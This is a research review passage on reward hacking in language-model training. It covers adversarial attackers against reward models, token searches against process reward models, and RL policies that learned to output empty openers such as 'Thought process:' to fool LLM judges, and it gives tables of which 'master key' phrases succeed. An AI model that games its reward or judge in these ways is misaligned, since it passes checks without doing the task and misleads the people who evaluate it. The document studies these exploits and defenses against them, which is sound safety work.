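A language model can produce these responses without unusual amounts of computation. The attacker differed from the ordinary policies in its reward. It started from the same 8-billion-parameter chat model and learned from its own samples with the same kind of algorithm. Training the attacker and training an ordinary policy each took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs.

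An adversarial response counts as a success if it scores above the reference policy's average on the target. An ordinary policy soon exceeds that average with good answers, and training then no longer favors a bad answer that barely clears it. In the researchers' preliminary analysis of the synthetic setting, the attacker's responses and the reference policy's had similar scores on the target. By the share formula, a response with no reward advantage stays as rare as it was at the start, whatever the value of $\beta$. Many of these attacks may therefore be easy to sample but earn too little reward for training to reinforce them.

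The second model's score also guides the attacker toward bad text. If dropping one comma lowers that score slightly, the attacker receives a small reward and can continue in that direction, while the target's score alone may not reward the same step. The researchers' ablations suggest that even an attacker trained to find disagreement usually fails unless the reward pushes it firmly toward low quality. The strict success rate fell from 92.91 to 16.41 percent when both models had equal weight, and to zero when the researchers removed the threshold.

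A longer ordinary run might still find these flaws. At the attacker's listed settings of 64 prompts and four responses per step, 150 steps would draw about 38,000 responses and 240 steps about 61,000. The longer run would be enough to sample exploits with starting probabilities down to about e^-11 (11 nats), compared with 12.5 nats in the earlier illustration. Some exploits also emerge late in training. To find out whether a longer run would converge on the attacker's responses, researchers would first have to compare the target's scores for those responses with its scores for the overoptimized policy's best outputs. More training might find the attacks if they scored higher, but the reward would not favor switching to them if they scored lower.

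Adv-RM also misses errors that the two reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In the synthetic setting, both models learned from the same labels, so a bias in those labels, for example toward long answers, would probably affect both. The attacker would then lose reward for exploiting that bias, because a high score from the second model counts against the attacker with a weight of about 10. Yet ordinary RLHF runs have most often exploited biases in the preference data, such as those toward length and agreement. The attacker, which searches among responses that ordinary policies seldom produce, therefore avoids some of the exploits that those policies often find.

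### Training on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used the attacks to make reward models more robust. They paired each adversarial response with an above-average response from the reference policy and marked the adversarial one as rejected and the other as preferred, which required no new human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

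Policies trained on the hardened reward models stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Their best performance was only slightly higher in the synthetic setting, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline. RewardBench scores barely differed, at 83.99 for the hardened model and 83.29 for the ordinary one. The whole procedure, which covers three reward models, two attackers and one final policy, took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

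One of the study's baselines makes it doubtful that the attacker had found the flaws that ordinary policies exploit, and that removing them delayed the decline. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposed a robust reward model that learns from mismatched responses to ignore features unrelated to the prompt. For example, if 80 percent of the preferred responses in a dataset are longer, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens.

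For each original pair, Liu and colleagues borrow the responses to two other prompts, which gives 14 new comparisons. A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one in eight of them, and two borrowed responses tie in the other six. A long or heavily formatted response that won under its own prompt loses or ties under another, so length and formatting become weaker predictors of which response wins.

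Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs. They tested an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new comparisons and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million examples, which implies that the model was off by that much on about a third of those tested. Some of these errors would be confident preferences between two irrelevant answers, which reveal a bias without any attack.

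The retrained model scored 84.15 percent on RewardBench, up from 80.61, though its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58 to 90.62. Policies trained with DPO on its preferences won 52.49 percent of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 33.46 percent for policies trained on the ordinary reward model's preferences, and their answers were almost 30 percent shorter. Liu and colleagues also planted a known flaw by adding a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the preferred training responses. When the reward models selected the best of 8 or 64 answers, the robust one selected answers with that phrase less often. They did not run online RL, in which a policy keeps sampling answers and receiving scores.

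Bukharin and colleagues found mismatched responses to be a strong baseline, although Adv-RM made training much more stable. The mismatched responses had succeeded as attacks 0 percent of the time, so a training example doesn't have to fool a reward model to make that model harder to overoptimize. Both methods may have a general effect on a reward model, such as making it give lower scores to unfamiliar text or less weight to features unrelated to the prompt. The responses of policies trained on Adv-RM's models also grew little in length, even though none of the three flaws described for the large models concerned length. That fits a general effect better than the repair of specific flaws.

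Other ways of making reward models more robust also help. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, used a regularization method called BSR. RLOO training with their 8-billion-parameter reward models cut answer length by 40 percent and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7 percent. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on misspellings, word swaps, gradient-guided token swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the token embeddings. Few policies would learn to misspell words for reward, but they report that the training led to less reward hacking and better-aligned policies.

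Tamber and colleagues also found that training against one family of attacks often fails to protect against another, and that combining several kinds works better. Their search scores 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates in all, and they warn that smaller budgets can make a reward model look more robust than it is. They note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their hardened models against standard attacks. Other attackers might therefore still succeed when Adv-RM stops finding successful attacks after two rounds.

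Adv-RM's lead over mismatched responses still suggests that its attacks add something useful. To show that the benefit comes from overlap between those attacks and the flaws that appear in ordinary runs, researchers would need to collect flawed outputs from ordinary runs, sort them into families, and check whether hardening removes the families the attacker had found but leaves the others.

### Attackers that stay closer to the policy

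Later work builds attackers that resemble the policy more closely. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a policy called the Hacker against a classifier called the Auditor, while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker starts from the same model that RLHF will later train, uses PPO and maximizes

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

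where $\pi_H$ is the Hacker and $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. Unlike Adv-RM's attacker, the Hacker has no second reward model to work against and pays a KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input. It is trained on preferred responses from the original dataset, labeled genuine, and the Hacker's outputs, labeled exploits. A store of past exploits is kept in training so that the Auditor can still detect them. In a second stage, a new policy trains on the gated reward $R(x,y) \cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$, where $A(x,y)$ is the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high scores, the estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. With $\gamma$ at 2, a response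 with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

The experiments covered sycophancy, long answers and code gaming, in which a model can see the tests and tailor its program to them. Ordinary PPO and the Hacker produced similar results. PPO raised the sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 72.4 percent, and a Hacker trained on all three tasks reached 68.9 percent. PPO raised the code gaming rate from 4.2 to 61.3 percent, and the Hacker reached 59.7 percent. This is better evidence than the Adv-RM comparison that attackers and policies find overlapping exploits, because an attacker with nearly the same objective and constraints as the policy produced the same exploits about as often.

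But Beigi and colleagues chose three exploits they already knew ordinary training could find, and built a coding environment that allowed one of them, so their rates don't show whether the Hacker also discovers flaws that an ordinary policy would never reach. The exploits also appeared at different times. Code gaming appeared early and abruptly, while on the sycophancy task the score and true performance rose together for a long period before they diverged. A run as short as Adv-RM's baseline could end during such a period.

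In one ablation, halving the Hacker's KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 weakened the resulting defense, raising code gaming from 18.4 to 22.8 percent. Raising the penalty to 0.2 instead left code gaming at 18.8 percent. Letting the attacker move further from the reference policy therefore did not improve the defense, which makes sense if the later policy can only reach exploits near its starting point. The differences are small, however, and come from three random seeds.

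When the researchers trained the defense separately for each task, it reduced sycophancy to 38.4 percent and code gaming to 19.6 percent. It also left code gaming 13.9 points lower than a retrained reward model did, a difference they attribute to the Auditor checking every response during training. Some of the Auditor's accuracy may come from learning to recognize who wrote the text, because its genuine examples are dataset responses and its exploits come from the Hacker. The researchers acknowledge that it may also miss failures that originate in the preference data, a limitation it shares with Adv-RM.

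Developers can instead examine what the policy writes while it trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a language model that reads the policy's responses, mainly those that training is reinforcing, and writes criteria describing suspicious patterns. A judge then checks new responses against the current list, and the policy loses reward for each match. Developers don't have to predict which exploits the policy can reach, because every pattern on the list comes from a response it has already sampled. The method can't warn developers before training begins, and it depends on a language model recognizing the exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapts alongside it may settle into reward hacking that is merely harder to see.

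## Process reward models tested by perturbation, token search and reinforcement learning

Researchers can also test the same reward model with both a direct attack and an ordinary training run, without building a special attacker. *Reward Under Attack*, by Rishabh Tiwari and colleagues, does this for process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. It uses fixed edits to existing solutions, a gradient search for tokens to add to them, and GRPO training with the reward model's score as the only reward. The token search failed against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but a policy trained to maximize that model's score reached a perfect one within 100 training steps without solving any problems.

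The other two models were the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. After each step, a Skywork model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole solution. The Qwen model learned to locate the first error, so they used its lowest step score instead. Both rewards range from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, so their values aren't directly comparable.

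The fixed edits covered the two 7-billion-parameter models, the token search covered all three models, and the RL runs covered only Skywork-1.5B and Qwen-7B.

### Eight fixed edits

The fixed edits make up PRM-BiasBench. It extends ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit. Four change only the presentation, and the other four damage the reasoning or its connection to the question. GPT-4o also checked that each edit had worked as intended, and the researchers inspected pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in reward, with the standard deviation in brackets.

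| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
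| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Changes in presentation had almost no effect on either model's rewards. Only two of the damaging edits sharply lowered the reward from Qwen, and none did for Skywork, though all of them should have. Removing the question lowered Qwen's reward by just 0.07 points, although without the question nobody can tell whether the solution answers it.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two models have opposite weaknesses. They say Skywork reliably detects a swapped question, with rewards typically falling by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to detect it. Their averages don't support this contrast, since Qwen's reward fell further than Skywork's. The evidence is stronger for the more general conclusion that both models often fail to detect broken reasoning in fluent text.

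An earlier version of *Reward Under Attack* contained only these edits and described process reward models as generally robust to superficial changes. That description fits the first four rows, but the edits only measure how the reward responds to changes chosen in advance, not whether a search could find changes that raise it.

### A gradient search for up to 100 tokens

In the second test, the researchers searched for a single string of 1, 50 or 100 tokens that would raise the average reward of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students. They then added the same string to eight solutions from the 2025 contest to see whether the attack transferred.

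Gradients need something continuous to adjust, so each position in the string starts as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and the reward model receives a blend of token embeddings. The search maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q, \tau \oplus e) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)$$

where $B$ is the set of flawed solutions $\tau$ to questions $q$, $e$ is the added string of $k$ tokens, and $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the distribution at position $i$. The weight $\lambda$ grows a thousandfold over 1,000 iterations, which pushes each distribution toward a single real token.

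| Reward model | No tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New problems, no tokens | New problems, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack succeeded against Skywork-1.5B and transferred almost completely. The strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A policy can easily write any one of these words, but *Reward Under Attack* does not report how probable the whole strings are under the policy's starting model, so it is unclear whether training could lead a policy to produce them.

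A single vector that didn't have to match any real token was enough to raise Skywork-1.5B's reward substantially, but a single real token added only 0.05 points. Attacks on embeddings can therefore overstate the danger from a policy, which can only write tokens.

Skywork-7B's scores barely changed. The two Skywork models use the same scoring rule, so the rule can't explain why the larger model was more resistant. The researchers suggest that its greater size helped.

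The search on Qwen was supposed to raise the reward but ended below the starting value of 0.658. The search failed, so an effective string may still exist. For one-token strings, the researchers could have settled the question by trying all of the roughly 152,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary on each of the eight solutions, which would take about 1.2 million evaluations. Tamber and colleagues warn that a weak search makes a reward model look robust, and their warning applies here.

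Eight solutions is also a very small sample. Qwen's average reward with no added tokens was 0.658 on the 2024 solutions and 0.287 on the 2025 ones, a bigger difference than any the search produced on that model. Skywork-1.5B's gain of 0.619 on new problems is too large for this much noise to explain, but the small changes for the two 7-billion-parameter models may be noise.

### Training on the score alone

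For the third test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using only the process reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Similar openers also fool generative judges.

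Of the two models given both tests, Qwen-7B resisted the token search but was exploited faster and more completely in training. Choosing between them by token search would therefore have favored the model that did worse in training. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and there was no RL run on Skywork-7B, which had also mostly resisted the search.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. An AIME year has 30 problems, so 3 to 4 percent is about one problem. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of them before training, which leaves little accuracy to lose and few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce. These runs show that the reward can rise without better answers, but not how the same reward models would affect a policy that could sometimes solve the problems.

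Accuracy can also fall under step-level rewards that don't come from a learned model. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded each segment of a solution by how often continuations sampled from that point reached the right answer. With a high weight on this reward, accuracy ended 12.4 percentage points lower than with training on final answers alone, although responses stayed about the same length as in runs with a low weight. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the policy found an error in a reward model, though in the Qwen-7B run the output itself does.

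### How much of the gain came from wording

The exploit in the Skywork run is harder to identify because the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To separate style from content, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

The starting policy's solutions had an average reward of 0.246, and the trained policy's had 0.641. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions reduced this to 0.472. Of the total gain of 0.395, 0.169 disappeared when the wording changed, and

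$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The researchers attribute this 43 percent to style and the remaining 57 percent to content. Content here covers everything that rephrasing leaves unchanged, which could include the length of a solution, its number of steps or a display of advanced methods. It doesn't mean better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so most of the 57 percent may be exploitation too.

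The drop of 0.169 is about eight times the average drop of 0.02 that rephrasing caused in the fixed edits. Part of the difference may come from the reward models, because the fixed edits were scored with Skywork-7B and this test used Skywork-1.5B, which was far easier to attack with added tokens. Rephrasing the starting policy's solutions and scoring them with Skywork-1.5B would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of reward model.

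The other difference is that the fixed edits started from solutions that nobody had optimized for the reward model, so their wording had no special advantage to lose. Training had made high-scoring wording more likely in the policy's solutions, and almost any rewording would undo some of that. Even on Skywork-7B, the effect of rephrasing varied across solutions, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An average effect near zero can include a few phrasings that raise the reward considerably, and training favors those. A policy can therefore gain a lot from style even if the reward model has low average sensitivity to style on ordinary solutions.

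### Why the minimum resists added tokens and rewards short answers

Qwen's scoring rule can explain why the token search failed and why the policy succeeded so quickly. Each step's score depends only on the question and the text up to that step, and adding a step can't raise the minimum step score.

The attacker had to leave the flawed solution in place. Tokens added at the end can't change the scores of earlier steps, so the researchers inserted Qwen's tokens between the question and the solution. The string had to raise the score of the worst step without pushing any other step's score below it, on eight different solutions at once. The researchers suggest that this requirement prevented the attack from working.

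The policy did not have this requirement, because it could leave out the solution. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no error, and training a model to find the first error does not teach it to give such a sentence a low score. If the response has only one step, that step's score is also the minimum.

Skywork counts only the last step's score, so a suffix that comes just before that score can influence it directly. But a response with only an opening sentence should score poorly, because Skywork's models estimate the chance of eventual success, and a weak policy that has only announced a solution to an AIME problem is unlikely to succeed.

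Different rules can treat the same response differently. Suppose a model that judges whether each step is correct gives a five-step solution scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.60. The policy could add five trivial steps that score 0.98 each, or stop after the first sentence.

| Rule for combining scores | Full solution | With five trivial steps added | First sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
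| Sum | 3.63 | 8.53 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Last step | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Using the minimum doesn't reward padding, but it strongly rewards stopping early. In this example, only the sum ranks the first sentence below the full solution. The empty answer scores well under the other rules because the model scores correctness rather than progress, so the minimum is only part of the explanation. To isolate the minimum's effect, researchers would need to run the token search and the training on one reward model under several rules.

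The policy could also reach this exploit easily. Chat models often begin with a sentence of this kind, so the policy only had to sample an early stop. GRPO would then strongly favor the short response over full solutions with low rewards. The policy may not have needed to sample such an early stop, since dropping the weakest steps one at a time could also raise the reward.

Cutting solutions off after the first step would probably have revealed the flaw, but none of the eight fixed edits cuts a solution short. This attack requires no gradients or new text. Each step's score ignores what follows, so the first step's score is already the reward the solution would get if it ended there, and it can be compared directly with the reward for the full solution.

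### Runs with other process reward models

Other teams have trained policies using step scores combined in different ways. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) set up PPO runs using the average, product, maximum and minimum of the scores. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues compared the sum with an approximate minimum, using their own 7-billion-parameter process reward model and a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$).

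With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, after about 12,800 responses. The reward model had scored planning steps above the steps that carry out the plan, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version of a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 49.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 39.5. At step 270, after about 138,000 responses, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell.

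This later failure resembles the one in *Reward Under Attack*. Policies trained on the process reward alone ended up producing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless first step can't reflect that nothing else will follow. The KL penalty could do little to prevent these replies. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward advantage of half a point offsets a KL divergence of 500 nats, far more than a two-word reply is likely to produce.

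In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared two rules for combining step scores. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions with GRPO and changed only the rule. With the mean, the reward approached 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points lower than before this training. With the minimum, the reward leveled off at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

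However, their method also gives zero reward to any response without a readable final answer, because the step scores alone might favor reasoning that never reaches one. This rules out the bare opening sentence. Their result supports the minimum as a defense against padding, but doesn't show that it is safe without this check. An empty opening followed by a guessed letter would pass the check, but the policy evidently didn't converge on that response.

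Some exploits instead make responses longer. In *PAPO* (2026), a policy trained only on a language model's ratings of its reasoning fell to 2.4 percent accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. On harder problems its responses grew to two or three times the usual length and drifted into filler, but they stayed well formatted and looked mathematical.

Errors in the step scores can also come from the training data. Agrawal (2026) reports in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that the labeled steps are mostly positive, and that reward models trained on them learn to favor fluent, plausible steps, including wrong ones. When a wrong step scores as well as a right one, no method of combining the scores can correct the error.

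Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, show how much the outcome can vary under the same rule. They reused Cheng and colleagues' code and approximate minimum with two new reward models that had the same architecture and training solutions. One learned from human labels, and the other, without labels, from a language model's own judgments of where the first error was.

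When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the supervised model's scores, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while a smaller policy lasted several hundred. With the unsupervised model, both policies finished training with no sign of reward hacking, although a third, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both reward models. These runs suggest that hacking is common but not certain within a normal training period, whereas Cheng and colleagues had called it inevitable when the process reward is the only signal.

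Cheng and colleagues had also found that checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. Gadetsky and colleagues found the same mixture less reliable, and some of their runs with the supervised model still ended in reward hacking. Before training, the two reward models performed almost equally well at picking the best of eight answers to problems from three mathematics benchmarks. The supervised model's choices were right 60.0 percent of the time and the unsupervised model's 60.1 percent.

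## Empty reasoning openers that a training run discovered

Some generative judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this flaw through a failed training run, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were using reinforcement learning to train a policy against a judge that compared each response with a reference answer. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that announce a solution, much like the opening sentence that earned a perfect score from Qwen's process reward model. The researchers then tested such phrases as a direct attack on other judges.

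### The failed run

The researchers trained a policy starting from Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They used 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset and trained with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method than PPO. They sampled four responses per question, or about 120,000 responses in one pass through the questions. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the initial KL coefficient was 0.01.

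During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's divergence from its starting model rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions from the same dataset. It answered 94.26 percent of them with only "Thought Process:". Another 5 percent of its answers were one of twelve similar phrases, mostly promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these empty responses.

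A KL coefficient of 0.01 was probably too small to stop the policy from learning to write only openers. If the starting model had a one-in-100,000 chance of writing only an opener, a policy that always did so would diverge from it by 11.5 nats, which would reduce the reward by 0.115 points. If honest attempts passed half the time, switching to an opener that passed 90 percent of the time would gain 0.4 points, more than three times the penalty. The researchers also normalized the rewards, which may have changed this tradeoff.

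### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues called these responses "master keys" and tested ten of them. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. Three were English openers: "Thought process:", "Solution" and a promise to solve the problem step by step. The other three were the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution".

They submitted each key as the whole response to every question in five test sets. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and a subset of NaturalReasoning (5,000 questions) cover general subjects, while GSM8K (1,319 school problems), MATH (5,000 harder problems) and AIME (933 competition problems) cover mathematics. No key answers any of the questions, so every acceptance is an error, and the false positive rate is the share of questions in a test set for which the judge accepted the key. The prompt for general-purpose judges instructed them to reject any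 solution that was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

The table gives the average rate over the ten keys, in percent. The last column gives the highest rate for any one key on any one test set. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that other teams fine-tuned to check answers.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
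| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
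| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The judges' averages range from 1.1 to 80.6 percent, and no test set is the hardest for all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on competition problems, where o1 was nearly perfect. An average can also obscure how vulnerable a judge is to a single key. On the AIME problems, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87 percent of the time and "Solution" 0.1 percent. A policy needs only one working key, so the highest rate may matter more in training than the average.

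Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 2024 and 2025. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two open models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2 percent of them and Qwen3.8-27B on 1.5 percent. With the same prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted it on 86 percent. But Qwen3.6-35B also accepted a single opening brace on 84.7 percent of the problems, so a judge that rejects the published openers can still accept another empty response. The study included no proprietary judges.

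### Judge size, reasoning and the question

A larger judge is not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 72-billion-parameter judge in the failed run agreed with human annotators almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90), so checking its verdicts on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem.

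The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the policy's response. The researchers occasionally saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer.

In a separate test, they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. The table compares both changes with the standard prompt, again using average false positive rates over the ten keys.

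| Test set | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

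Removing the question nearly eliminated false positives in mathematics, which supports the researchers' explanation. This also fits the results in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), where Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2 percent of attacks on average when the prompt left out the question. Removing the question helped much less with the 72-billion-parameter judge on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues also caution that on general subjects, a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

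Reasoning and voting helped the larger judge on three test sets but made the smaller one worse on all five. The smaller judge's error rate was 87.6 percent on school problems, 51.6 percent on MATH and 4.2 percent on competition problems. This pattern would fit a judge that accepts an empty response whenever it can solve the problem itself, because reasoning lets it work out the solution. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

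Majority voting reduces errors only when the judge is wrong less than half the time. If each of five independent verdicts has a 30 percent chance of accepting a key, the majority accepts it 16 percent of the time. If each has a 70 percent chance, the majority accepts it 84 percent of the time.

### A search for more keys

To see whether other phrases would work, Zhao and colleagues collected about 1.5 million short sentences and single words from sources such as Wikipedia, worked math solutions and a dictionary. They used a small language model to represent each entry as a vector. For each of the three English keys, they picked two of the five nearest entries at random and tested them on GPT-4o.

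All six new phrases worked to some extent. "Let's do this step by step." fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems, nearly as often as the original key, and "mental process" succeeded on 16.1 percent. Across the five test sets, the new phrases succeeded 17.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 27.9 percent for the three keys they came from.

The flaw therefore extends to many similar phrases, and a policy could still use others if a list of known keys were blocked. But this search can only find phrases that resemble known keys. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) starts without known keys and searches each judge's own next-token predictions instead. It reports false positive rates above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

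### Training a judge to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the flaw by training on examples of it. They started with an existing set of 160,000 responses labelled by Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that had failed as a judge. They sampled 20,000 of the questions and had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task without solving anything, and labelled it as wrong.

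Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples produced two judges, called Master-RMs. They accepted the ten keys 0.1 and 0.8 percent of the time on average. Their highest rates for a single key were 2.9 and 5.4 percent, both on NaturalReasoning. None of the ten keys appeared in the training data, so the judges had learned to reject more than the exact phrases they trained on. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human annotators about as well as GPT-4o did.

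However, most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B may come from ordinary training on judged answers and a different prompt rather than from the truncated solutions. Multi-sub RM started from the same model and trained on only the original 160,000 examples, and its average rate was already 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the untuned model. That difference is about nine-tenths of the total drop. The truncated solutions mainly removed the rest, including a rate of about 11 percent for several keys on NaturalReasoning.

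The ten-key test also doesn't show how well a Master-RM would resist exploitation as a training reward. The paper reports no RL run with one, and a policy would not be limited to phrases like those in the test. Repeating the failed run with a Master-RM as the judge, and the same policy, questions and settings, would test this.

### Why the policy could reach these phrases

As in the run against Qwen's process reward model, the policy only had to stop after a common opener. The probability of this response is the probability of the opener times the probability of ending the text there. The second factor is probably much smaller, but training can raise it quickly because it depends on a single token.

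The policy also didn't need partial rewards, because the first accepted opener earned the full reward. On questions the policy usually got wrong, that opener could be the only one of the four responses to earn any reward. Many phrases worked, so the policy could start with whichever it sampled.

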